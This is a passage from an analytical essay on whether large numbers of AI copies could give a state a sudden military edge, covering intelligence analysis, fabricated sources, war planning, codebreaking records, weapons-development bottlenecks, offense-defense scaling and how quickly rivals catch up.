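Copies can't analyse evidence that nobody has collected. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger. Without photographs, CIA analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union had never put offensive missiles in a place like Cuba before, and wrongly concluded that it had not done so now. Brenner, who once headed US counterintelligence policy, thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

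The same crisis also offers evidence for the opposite view. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected missiles before any photograph showed them. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would not send advanced anti-aircraft weapons to Cuba unless it had something important to protect. His analysts knew about those weapons too, so better reasoning could have made up for some of the missing evidence. The title of a 2018 article by Shane Britten, *Intelligence Failures Are Analytical Failures*, expresses this view more generally (cited in Skiadas, 2025, *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier*).

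Pruet and colleagues think AI might infer some secrets from unprotected information. In the extreme case, it could roughly reconstruct what ministers said in a closed meeting without a spy or a leak. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told them that enemies might find American forces through patterns in how they operate. Her example is more plausible, because forces repeat their routines and leave traces each time, while a leader's decision in a single crisis offers much less to work from.

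### Forged evidence

AI copies with the same weights and the same files are more likely than a thousand human analysts to all accept a forged document. A few of the humans may have seen the trick before or have their own reasons to distrust the source. Grossman and Goldman (2026) point out in *From Data to Victory* that an adversary can attack every step in building and deploying an AI model, beginning with the data.

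AI also makes lying easier. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, expects people to use language models to invent secrets and sell them to intelligence services. Until now, few people have had the skill to keep up a false story for years under questioning. A model can write the story, keep its details consistent and produce supporting documents.

Even good vetting could fail if the number of fabricators grew. In a hypothetical case, 100 genuine sources and 100 fabricators approach an agency that rejects 90% of fabricators and, by mistake, 10% of genuine sources. It accepts 90 genuine sources and 10 fabricators. If AI multiplies the fabricators by ten and the vetting stays as accurate, the agency accepts 90 genuine sources and 100 fabricators. Mulligan cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory. Even if it did as well in the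 field, which he doubts, about 17% of the accepted sources would be fabricators after the tenfold increase.

Copies can also help expose lies. They have time to compare each claim with thousands of intercepts, images and travel records, so a liar has to fit the story to much more evidence. DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts* describes a constant arms race between people who create false data and people who build tools to detect it. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, concludes that human sources will become more valuable because an agency can test their reliability over the years. If he is right, a state with unlimited analysts would still be short of trusted human sources, which it can't copy.

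### Judging intentions

Grossman and Goldman see the shortage of good data as a basic limit on AI in warfighting. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) points out that commercial tests of AI models are a poor guide to military planning, which rarely has a single correct answer. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), from the CIA's journal, warns that models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may give them too much weight because they sound authoritative. More copies would produce more of these hypotheses without making them easier to reject.

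Pruet and colleagues report that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. An agency can check an AI's forecasts once the dates have passed, but it needs many questions to build a track record. At the usual statistical standard, it would need about 120 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that a forecaster who is right 80% of the time beats a 70% benchmark. It could collect that many within months on troop movements or parliamentary votes, but surprise attacks are far too rare. Skill at forecasting common events may carry over to surprise attacks, though an enemy planning one will try to prevent that.

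Governments also respond to forecasts, and their response can change the outcome, whereas carrying an umbrella, as Brenner notes, won't stop the rain. A government warned of an attack may mobilise, and the enemy may then call off the attack. It is then hard to tell whether the warning was mistaken or useful. In his longer article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025), Brenner expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate strategic surprises.

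### What a commander can absorb

Good analysis has no effect if the person in charge ignores it. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. Brenner's most recent example is President Trump, who was sure that Iran's leaders would fall from power before they could block the Strait of Hormuz. By Brenner's account, the US government misjudged how Iran would respond, even though it could strike a thousand targets in a day.

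Even open-minded commanders have limited time. According to Probasco, Army leaders hoped that Maven would let a unit make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

More analysis can still help a commander who can't read more of it. A staff might write 100 reports a day, of which the commander reads the 20 ranked highest. With AI copies, the staff might produce 10,000, and the commander would still read 20. If the quality of reports follows a bell curve and the ranking is perfect, the average report the commander reads improves from 1.4 standard deviations above the mean to 3.2. If the ranking has a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality, the average improves from 0.4 to 1.0. The hundredfold increase in reports therefore helps, but by much less than a hundredfold,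 and the benefit depends mostly on how accurate the ranking is.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes replacing the short finished report with a searchable record of the analysis, including the alternative hypotheses that analysts considered. Staff who doubted a conclusion could then query the record instead of relying on a summary that left out the doubts. The record could hold more than a report can, but staff would still need the time and curiosity to query it.

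### Planning further ahead than the opponent

A military staff usually works out a few courses of action, tests each against likely enemy responses, and recommends one to the commander. It rarely has time to examine more. Language models can draft such options quickly, but *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) finds little research on fitting AI into the planning procedures that armies follow.

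The best argument for a sudden change in planning is Pruet and colleagues' argument about traps. In a trap, the side that sees further ahead offers its opponent an attractive move that does harm only several decisions later. For example, a retreating army might leave a good road open so that the enemy moves its fuel depots forward along it and comes to depend on a bridge that the retreating army can destroy later.

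The value of such a trap changes abruptly with how far ahead the opponent plans. If it gains its maker 100 points when the opponent falls for it and loses 20 when the opponent declines, it is worth setting whenever the chance of success is above one in six. If the harm comes at the eighth decision, the trap gains 100 points against an opponent who always looks exactly seven decisions ahead, but loses 20 once that opponent can look eight ahead. Pruet and colleagues expect new options to open in jumps as a side's planning depth passes the depth of typical traps. They also worry that AI will make traps so easy to make that they spread even when neither side wants to escalate.

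More computing can provide this extra depth, but only slowly. A planner who weighs ten options at every decision must examine 10 million sequences to look seven decisions ahead and a billion to look nine ahead. Each extra decision takes ten times the computing, so a thousandfold increase adds only three. A planner who can narrow each choice to three serious options gets about six extra decisions from the same increase. A large advantage in copies can therefore become a small advantage in foresight, which could still be decisive if there are traps that only the side looking further ahead can see.

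This reasoning treats war as something like chess, where both players know the rules and can see the whole board. A planner at war must also guess how each move will turn out. If each guess is right 90% of the time, the whole sequence is more likely right than wrong only up to six decisions. At 95% the limit is 13 decisions, and at 99% it is 68. Better reasoning can make guesses more accurate, but it can't remove errors that come from chance, hidden information or an enemy who hasn't yet decided what to do. A planner can prepare for several outcomes at each step, but then there are many more sequences to examine. On this point Pruet and colleagues cite a method that helps language models search through possible steps and a theory of how people reason in games, neither of which is evidence from war.

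An opponent can also escape a trap without noticing it. A force with large reserves may survive a mistake that would destroy a more stretched one, and a commander may refuse the attractive move simply out of caution. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an adversary to change the problem once AI gets good at solving it, for instance by attacking an alliance's unity instead of its army.

Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 looks like a deep trap, because each advance seemed a success until his army had outrun its supplies. Historians disagree about how much of this the Russians planned. But Armand de Caulaincourt, Napoleon's former ambassador to Russia, had warned him that the Tsar would retreat and rely on the winter to defeat the French, so the invasion did not fail for lack of foresight among Napoleon's staff.

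Deeper planning would probably help most with supply. Fuel use, road capacity and repair times are far more predictable than an enemy's intentions, and Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect machines to do best at logistics. An army could test the idea by playing AI planners of different depths against each other in simulated campaigns and recording how often the deeper one wins through a trap. The simulation would provide the automatic check that planning normally lacks, but a planner trained this way might learn to exploit faults in the simulation that don't exist in war.

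## Weapons research, codebreaking and engineering

A codebreaker, unlike most military planners, can tell within seconds whether an idea has worked, because the message becomes readable. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States, think such quick checks will change how states pursue military research.

### Thousands of unlikely attempts

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) consider technical problems that need doctoral-level knowledge of several fields but have solutions that are easy to check. In their main example, six mathematicians look for a better way to factor large numbers, which would break a common kind of encryption. Each earns $20,000 a month, and a very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, so an idea costs $1.44 million. They estimate that AI agents can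 generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so the agents are better value even if an attempt is almost five million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea.

This result depends on how much thought goes into each attempt. At the May 2026 price of GPT-5.5, 30 cents pays for 10,000 tokens, or about 20 minutes of human thought by Epoch AI's conversion. Advances in number theory usually take longer. The table compares the team's idea with AI attempts that use different amounts of thought.

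| What one AI attempt involves | Cost | Chance of success at which AI becomes cheaper than the team |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | $0.30 | 1/4,800,000 of the team's |
| As many tokens as six people think in a year | $10,800 | 1/133 of the team's |
| A year's work for six people, at the $3,600 per researcher-day that OpenAI's figures imply | $5.4 million | 3.75 times the team's |

The first two rows leave out the cost of the text the agents read, and the third relies on a crude interpretation of a staff survey. Still, the range is so wide that token prices can't settle the argument. The argument is strongest for problems where a short, odd idea might work and nobody has had time to try many such ideas.

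Shallow attempts by copies of one model also tend to repeat one another. But a single model is trained on literature from every field, which is more than a team of six people has read. Generous and colleagues cite materials science research by Sourati and Evans that found discovery slowed by more than half on average when the people who held the necessary ideas were separated by several acquaintances. In some cases the delay exceeded a decade.

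The authors propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science" at national laboratories like their own, so they have an institutional interest in the conclusion. They give no evidence for their guess that adversaries are using AI to evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs a week, or soon will be. They also wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. Their better argument is that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents would find, so a state can only learn by trying.

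### Which answers are cheap to check

Besides codebreaking, the authors name undersea detection and shaped charges, which are explosives that concentrate their force in one direction, mainly to pierce armour. Checking results takes far more resources in some of these three areas than in others.

A machine can check by itself whether it has broken a code, but it can test a method of detecting submarines only on recordings for which somebody already knows where the submarines were. A navy has more recordings of its own submarines than of an enemy's. False alarms make the test harder. Suppose a sensor network examines a million patches of sea a day, ten of which contain a submarine. If it raises a false alarm in one empty patch per thousand, it reports about a thousand empty patches along with the ten real ones. Reducing the false alarms to one a day requires a rate of one in a million. To confirm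 that rate with 95% confidence, the navy needs about three million recordings of water that it knows was empty, with no false alarm in any of them. It also has to send quiet submarines to sea to find out how many the method misses.

Shaped charges fall between the two. A computer can compare candidate designs, but only a physical firing can confirm that one works. A firing costs much less than a naval exercise, though a test range can carry out only a limited number each year. The potential gains are also smaller, because armies have been refining these weapons since the Second World War.

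### The RSA records of September 2026

RSA encryption works because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but can't easily recover them from the product. The company that first sold it published a series of such products as a challenge. In 2020 a team factored one that was 829 bits (binary digits) long. The calculation took about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines for a few months, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020).

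That record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Scientific American initially reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI. In a later technical account, he credited the company's Devin agents with helping to write and speed up the code, tune its settings and organise the computing, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language summary by kjfriedo. Lu used the same algorithm and open-source program as the 2020 team, but moved the heaviest parts to GPUs, the kind of chip that also runs AI models. This made the longest stage about ten times cheaper than with the best previous public method. The whole calculation still took about 4,900 GPU-days over two weeks and cost an estimated $414,000.

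Sixteen days after Lu's result, Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude and idle GPUs to factor an 896-bit number (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Claude adapted existing factoring software, and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Weis posted the two factors in *RSA-896* (2026), and anyone can check them with one multiplication.

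The two records set in 16 days, after six years without one, were a fairly small jump by AI Impacts' method. Between the 768-bit record of December 2009 and the 829-bit record of February 2020, the largest factored number grew by about six bits a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 868 bits by September 2026. Lu's number was therefore slightly behind the old trend, and Weis's was between four and five years ahead of it, less than half the ten years needed for a moderate discontinuity. Much of the jump came from catching up after the six-year gap, as with the surge in reported software flaws once companies paid for the search.

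Agents reduced the skilled labour needed for these projects far more than the computing. The usual formula for this algorithm's running time implies that factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much computing as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. If the work divided perfectly, 100,000 chips could do it in under four days. A 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much computing as RSA-896, which would occupy the 27 million chips of Berg and Ho's national project for nearly 40,000 years. A better method could make that calculation practical, but adding more AI copies and chips can't.

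### New mathematics

AI systems have started to find better codebreaking methods. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures and factor the keys with fewer resources. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that another Google system proved later that month that a factoring algorithm always runs within a certain time. This advance was theoretical, because codebreakers already had an algorithm in the same speed class, though nobody had proved that it always performs that well.

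A result can thus be correct, and easy to confirm, without having any military use. Anthropic's unreleased models produced another example, a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Although a machine can check a theorem, people had to work out this one's practical importance. Anthropic sent its findings to outside cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) judged that against the standards as they are now used, the attack needs vastly more computing than older attacks that were already impractical. The attack matters because it shows how slowly security would grow if engineers scaled the standards up. The reviewers expected improvements soon but couldn't say whether these would ever reduce the computing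 needed to break the standards.

The most important result came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. They don't affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. But both companies are moving up the replacement of their own encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. This strongly supports the codebreaking example from Los Alamos, whose researchers knew of no comparable breakthrough little more than a year earlier.

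Codebreaking could also change a military balance faster than most research could. States record encrypted messages that they can't yet read, hoping to decrypt them later. Pruet and colleagues discuss this practice in connection with quantum computers. A state that found a practical attack could start decrypting its archive the same day, without building anything, and could use AI copies to read the results. The cost of computing might still limit how much it could decrypt. If every key cost as much to break as RSA-260, a billion dollars would break about 2,400 keys, so the state would have to choose its targets.

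### A century of undersea science in ten years

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter attack because an enemy can't find them all and destroy them first. Pruet and colleagues, who include one of the Los Alamos authors, imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, reaching the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines and expects to keep them in service until late this century. Before the twelfth went on its first patrol, sensing would be about fifty years ahead of the level planners had expected the boats to face at retirement.

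The authors offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. They note that researchers are using AI to detect faint magnetic signals under water and to look for superconductors that would make better sensors, but no breakthrough in such materials had been confirmed when they wrote. They are mainly concerned that a navy can't respond at the same speed. Work on the first Columbia-class boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues.

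A tenfold speedup is a demanding assumption. By Amdahl's law, it requires that AI can speed up work that now takes at least nine-tenths of the time spent on progress in the field. If half the time goes on building instruments and testing them at sea, then progress would only double in pace even if AI made the rest instantaneous, and the field would reach in 2040 the point it would otherwise have reached in 2050. The submarines would face that level of sensing early in their service even without the speedup. Finding them also requires turning a scientific result into a network of working sensors, which someone has to manufacture and lay across an ocean.

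### What instant design leaves undone

Most weapons share this problem with sensors. A missile programme might take ten years: three for design, two to build prototypes, three to test them and two to equip a factory. Even if AI reduced the design time to zero, the first production missile would still take seven years.

| What changes | Years to the first production missile |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
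| Design takes no time | 7 |
| Design takes no time and testing takes half as long | 5.5 |
| As above, and workers equip the factory during testing | 4 |

A government can reach the last row only by paying for a factory before it knows that the missile works. It could take that risk today without AI. Instant design alone would let a government field about four generations of missile instead of three in thirty years, which is useful but hardly abrupt.

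The example probably understates what AI could do, because engineers also think during the other stages. Part of the three years of testing is spent working out why a missile failed and how to change it, and AI copies could shorten that part. But building an arsenal takes longer than building the first missile. A factory that makes 200 a year needs five years to make a thousand, however good the design.

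### Weak links

Economists have studied this problem as one of weak links, steps that hold back everything else however well the other steps go. Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied similar reasoning to AI, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

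A standard formula shows what the disagreement turns on. Let x be the amount of skilled thinking in a weapons programme and y the amount of everything else, such as materials, tests and factory time, both starting at 1. If thinking has a weight of 30%, output is

(0.3x^r + 0.7y^r)^(1/r)

where r sets how easily thinking can take the place of the rest. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). At zero, each input is useless without more of the other. The higher the elasticity, the more one can make up for a shortage of the other.

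| Elasticity of substitution | Output when thinking grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 7.9 times |
| 2 | 104 times |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as instant design in the missile example. The economists expect a value below 1 because when one part of the economy becomes far more productive, its share of spending tends to fall. In the classic case, farming, cheap food left people spending a larger share of their income on everything else. Cheap design would likewise leave a defence ministry spending most of its budget on tests and factories. Epoch AI's *GATE* model, which allows for very fast growth from AI, also includes production bottlenecks of this kind and a cost for adding factories and machines quickly.

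There is no comparable evidence on the elasticity for weapons, which probably rises with time. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected AI to get around most of the limits on intelligence eventually, for example by inventing a faster kind of experiment or persuading people to change a rule. Until then the limits can be strict. Particle physicists, for example, can't reason their way past a shortage of accelerator data, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. He also thought experiments and hardware need some minimum number of rounds, because people learn things from them that nobody could deduce. He forecast 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, the same tenfold rate as in the submarine scenario.

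Amodei's account supports the case for large military change more than for sudden change. If thinking replaces tests and factories only after years of effort, then a thousandfold increase in engineers in one day would raise military power gradually over the following years. Rivals would have time to see at least part of the buildup.

### Replacing tests with thought

Simulation is the most obvious way to reduce the number of tests needed. Generous and colleagues point to FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts weather 45,000 times as fast as conventional simulation. At that speed, a calculation that would have taken five years takes about an hour. They estimate that faster hardware alone would not have achieved this until about 2045, more than twenty years later. They consider weather representative of the complex physics behind many modern weapons.

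But FourCastNet learned from decades of weather records, and a new kind of weapon has no such records. The United States has maintained its nuclear warheads without an explosive test since 1992, partly through simulation, but it had data from more than a thousand earlier tests. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Pruet and colleagues quote, also warn that a system that predicts well from a wrong theory may keep researchers using that theory for longer.

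Even an imperfect simulation can save a lot of testing. Suppose agents propose 100,000 designs, ten of which are real improvements, and a test range can test 100 a year. Finding the first good one by testing in random order would take about 91 years on average. If a simulation passes all ten good designs and wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones, about 1,010 remain, and finding a good one takes about 11 months on average. But if none of the designs is good, testing the thousand that pass takes ten years. A model that searches for high scores may also select designs that score well because of the simulation's errors, which would raise the share of bad designs that pass.

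Materials research illustrates the problem. Generous and colleagues credit AI with nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, about 160 years' worth at the earlier rate of discovery. These are computational predictions, and laboratories had made only a tiny fraction of them. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

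Copies can also choose tests better. If a fault has a thousand possible causes, engineers who rule them out one at a time need about 500 tests on average, but only ten if each test can rule out half the remaining causes. At one test a week, that is ten weeks instead of nearly ten years. Carlini used this method to find bugs in the compiler project. Good engineers already work this way where they can, so copies help most when a problem is too complicated for people to see how to split the possible causes in half. A state with money can shorten the wait further by building several prototypes and testing them at the same time.

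### Weapons that are mostly software

The objection about factories is weakest when the hardware already exists. Armies in Ukraine have large numbers of small drones, which according to Pruet and colleagues have helped undermine old assumptions about whether large weapons platforms can survive. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but software can guide the drone over the last stretch without that link. Kateryna Bondar, writing for CSIS in 2025, put the success rate of attacks at 10 to 20% without such software and 70 to 80% with it.

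If software raises the hit rate of an army's 100,000 drones from 15% to 75%, they make 75,000 hits instead of 15,000. To get the same result with the old software, the army would need 400,000 more drones, which would take four years to build if its factories make 100,000 a year. It can copy the new software to every drone that has a suitable camera and processor. Testing is also less of an obstacle for drones. An army that flies thousands of expendable drones a day gets thousands of tests a day, whereas a navy may get a few chances a year to try a new sensor against a quiet submarine.

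Such a gain is limited, however. Once 75% of drones hit their targets, perfect guidance can add only a third more hits. After that, the army needs more drones or more explosive power, even if it has a thousand times as many programmers.

The submarine scenario would be most sudden if it worked the same way. Navies already have microphones on the seabed and sonar on ships. If better detection required only a better way to interpret their signals, a navy could apply it across its existing network without building new sensors. The other side's submarines would become easier to find but would still look as safe as before to their owners.

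Delivering software to the field can still take longer than writing it. In February 1991, a software timing error stopped a Patriot missile-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US Army had released a corrected version nine days earlier, according to the US General Accounting Office, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

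## What rivals and defenders do with their own copies

While an army is still delivering new software to its units, its enemy can work on a response. The last premise of the copying argument is that rivals can't respond in time. Whether it holds depends on how long the leader stays ahead and how large numbers of copies on both sides affect the balance between attack and defence.

### When both sides add copies

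Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defence can change as both sides spend more. Analysts often describe this ratio as fixed, so that if an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million should overcome $2 million. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half a border. If both sides double their spending, the defender can wall off the whole border, which makes its wall much more than twice as useful. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army avoided in 1940. Cost was an important reason why France hadn't extended them along the Belgian border.

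Their model of hacking follows the same logic. A defender's software has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect to have this many useful flaws:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table applies the formula to software with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

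| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. The last part of the defender's search is the most valuable, because an attacker must find an average of 2 flaws to get one the defender has missed if the defender has found 50 percent of them, 10 if it has found 90 percent, and 100 if it has found 99 percent.

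The copying argument concerns a sudden gain by only one side. If the attacker goes from finding 10 flaws to finding all 100 while the defender still finds 10, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises from 9 to 90. In a search of this kind, that advantage lasts only until the defender has enough copies to find all 100 flaws. The number the attacker can use then falls to zero, even if it still has ten times as many copies as the defender.

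The model leaves out several things that would slow the defender's recovery. It treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although repairs to many military systems take a long time to install. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although developers add code every day. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defence to win decisively only if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared. The last few flaws may also be hard to find. If each side makes 300 random finds among the 100 flaws, many of them repeats, each will have found about 95, and the attacker will still know of about five that the defender has missed.

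A defender that searches its software with the same model as its attacker will find most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the attacker does worse when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, and they thought automated tools might do so more often than human searchers. The similarity that makes a thousand copies poor at correcting each other's errors by voting therefore helps the defender.

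The pattern also appears in their model of a ground invasion. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for 1,000 soldiers a side, and each defender can stop two attackers. The defender spreads its army evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates its army at as few points as possible. With 1,000 soldiers on each side, 800 attackers get through. With 3,000 on each side, 1,200 do. With 5,000, none do, because the 500 defenders at each point can stop all 1,000 attackers who fit there.

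Missile defence is an exception, because interceptors get in one another's way when too many are in the air. If each interceptor hits 70% of the time and the defender fires two at every missile, 9% of the missiles get through. That is about one missile in an attack of ten but 90 in an attack of a thousand, so the attacker gains when both sides build more. Drone swarms could favour either side. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so they might eventually fill the space around a ship, but Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this was far from certain.

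More recent writing on cyber conflict only partly supports their forecast. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts opportunities for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term. A CSET review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considered how AI would affect each. It concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer.

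### How a weaker side can adapt

A rival with fewer or worse copies can also change how it fights. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, gives a preliminary assessment of four contests that recur in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report considers what happens when human brainpower no longer limits armed forces, which is very close to the copying argument's starting point.

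The RAND report weighs quantity against quality using Lanchester's square law, an equation from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Germany's Me 262 jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51 in 1945, so a threefold advantage in numbers was enough to offset it. In the report's modern example, 300 jets face 950 simpler drones. If a jet's quality is nine times a drone's, the jets' strength is 810,000 and the drones' is 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

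Under Lanchester's square law, a state gains less from improving its aircraft than from adding more of them. If a thousand extra engineers made its aircraft twice as lethal, its rival could restore the balance with 41% more aircraft. AI also makes extra aircraft cheaper, since an aircraft without a pilot needs no life support or ejection seat. The RAND team estimated that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so 200 J-20s would cost about as much as 950 robotic fighters. But the square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every opponent, which is rarely true in a large battle. The rival also needs the factories to build the extra aircraft.

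The report introduces "fog of war machines", AI systems that hide a force by coordinating decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. A state facing an enemy with thousands of image analysts could use its own AI copies to give them thousands of false targets. The report adds that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. But an approximate answer can be good enough to aim a missile, so gaps in the data are a better reason than computational difficulty to expect that forces will still be able to hide.

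The RAND team expected less change in command. Armies let local units decide how to achieve the objectives that senior leaders set, partly because the units have information that headquarters lacks. Adding AI copies at headquarters doesn't supply that information. In cyber conflict, the team thought AI could help defenders most by writing software with fewer flaws, which would reduce N in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Defensive AI systems would also become targets, and an attacker who gained control of one could reach everything it protects.

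Burdette and his co-authors advised the US military to use AI for mass, deception, local initiative and cyber resilience. Its rivals can do the same. Writing after the 2026 war with Iran, Scharre (2026) argues that they already are, because cheap drones and AI have spread to smaller states and armed groups. He doesn't expect the United States to have the kind of lead in these technologies that it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

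### The case for a lasting lead

Those who expect a lasting lead think AI differs from drones because it can speed up its own development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research, after which millions of copies could make a decade of progress in about a year. He compared the possible military result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with far better technology destroyed much of the Iraqi army and lost a few hundred soldiers.

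At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead equals five years of earlier progress. If the rival speeds up in the same way when it reaches the same point, it stays six months behind, and the leader keeps that five-year advantage for as long as the fast progress continues. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 1.9 times the historical rate, a six-month lead equals less than a year of earlier progress.

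Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper, applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. It estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and that the right policies could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. It predicts that the lead will grow because developers with more computing power can run more experiments, and because AI models increasingly help build their successors.

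The paper's strongest evidence concerns chips. One analysis it cites forecasts that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimates that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022, so an elevenfold gap would widen an existing advantage.

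Anthropic gains from the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers for customers, and it wants the US government to restrict their access to chips, punish them for training models on the output of American ones, and promote American AI abroad. The figures on chips come from others and may well be right, but the forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead is Anthropic's own and depends on the government doing what the company asks.

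The value of an elevenfold advantage in copies depends on the work. Suppose one country can run 1.1 million copies and a second can run 100,000. If 100,000 copies can search all the software that matters, the first country's extra million add nothing to that search. In open-ended research, where copies often duplicate one another's ideas, Jones's growth model implies that the first country would have 3.3 to 6 times as many new ideas as the second, for values of λ (the model's duplication parameter) between 0.5 and 0.75. If computing in both countries grows 3.4-fold a year, the second will reach the first's present total in about two years.

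### From a better model to a better army

Anthropic also argues that a government could field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years", citing autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating drone swarms as examples. This is credible for software flaws, as the response to Mythos Preview showed, and plausible for drones that already have the right hardware. For most other military work, the evidence suggests a longer delay. The US Army's task force needed about six months just to map out agents for one type of cyber team.

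Chinese officers seem to share Danzig's concern about absorption. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 publications linked to the Chinese military. The writers discuss using AI to find and strike targets faster and to manage supplies, but they also complain of scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI. The articles end in July 2025, and what officers write in journals may differ from what their units do.

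Slow absorption affects both sides, so it doesn't by itself favour the rival, but it shortens the useful part of any lead. If the leader is 12 months ahead but takes nine months to put a new model into service, and its rival takes three, the leader fields the capability only six months before the rival does. Anthropic partly accepts this point, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

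### How quickly rivals catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the quality of cheap and expensive models will converge. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from better chips and methods. To measure the models, they use loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and an established formula that relates it to C, the number of operations used in training:

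loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

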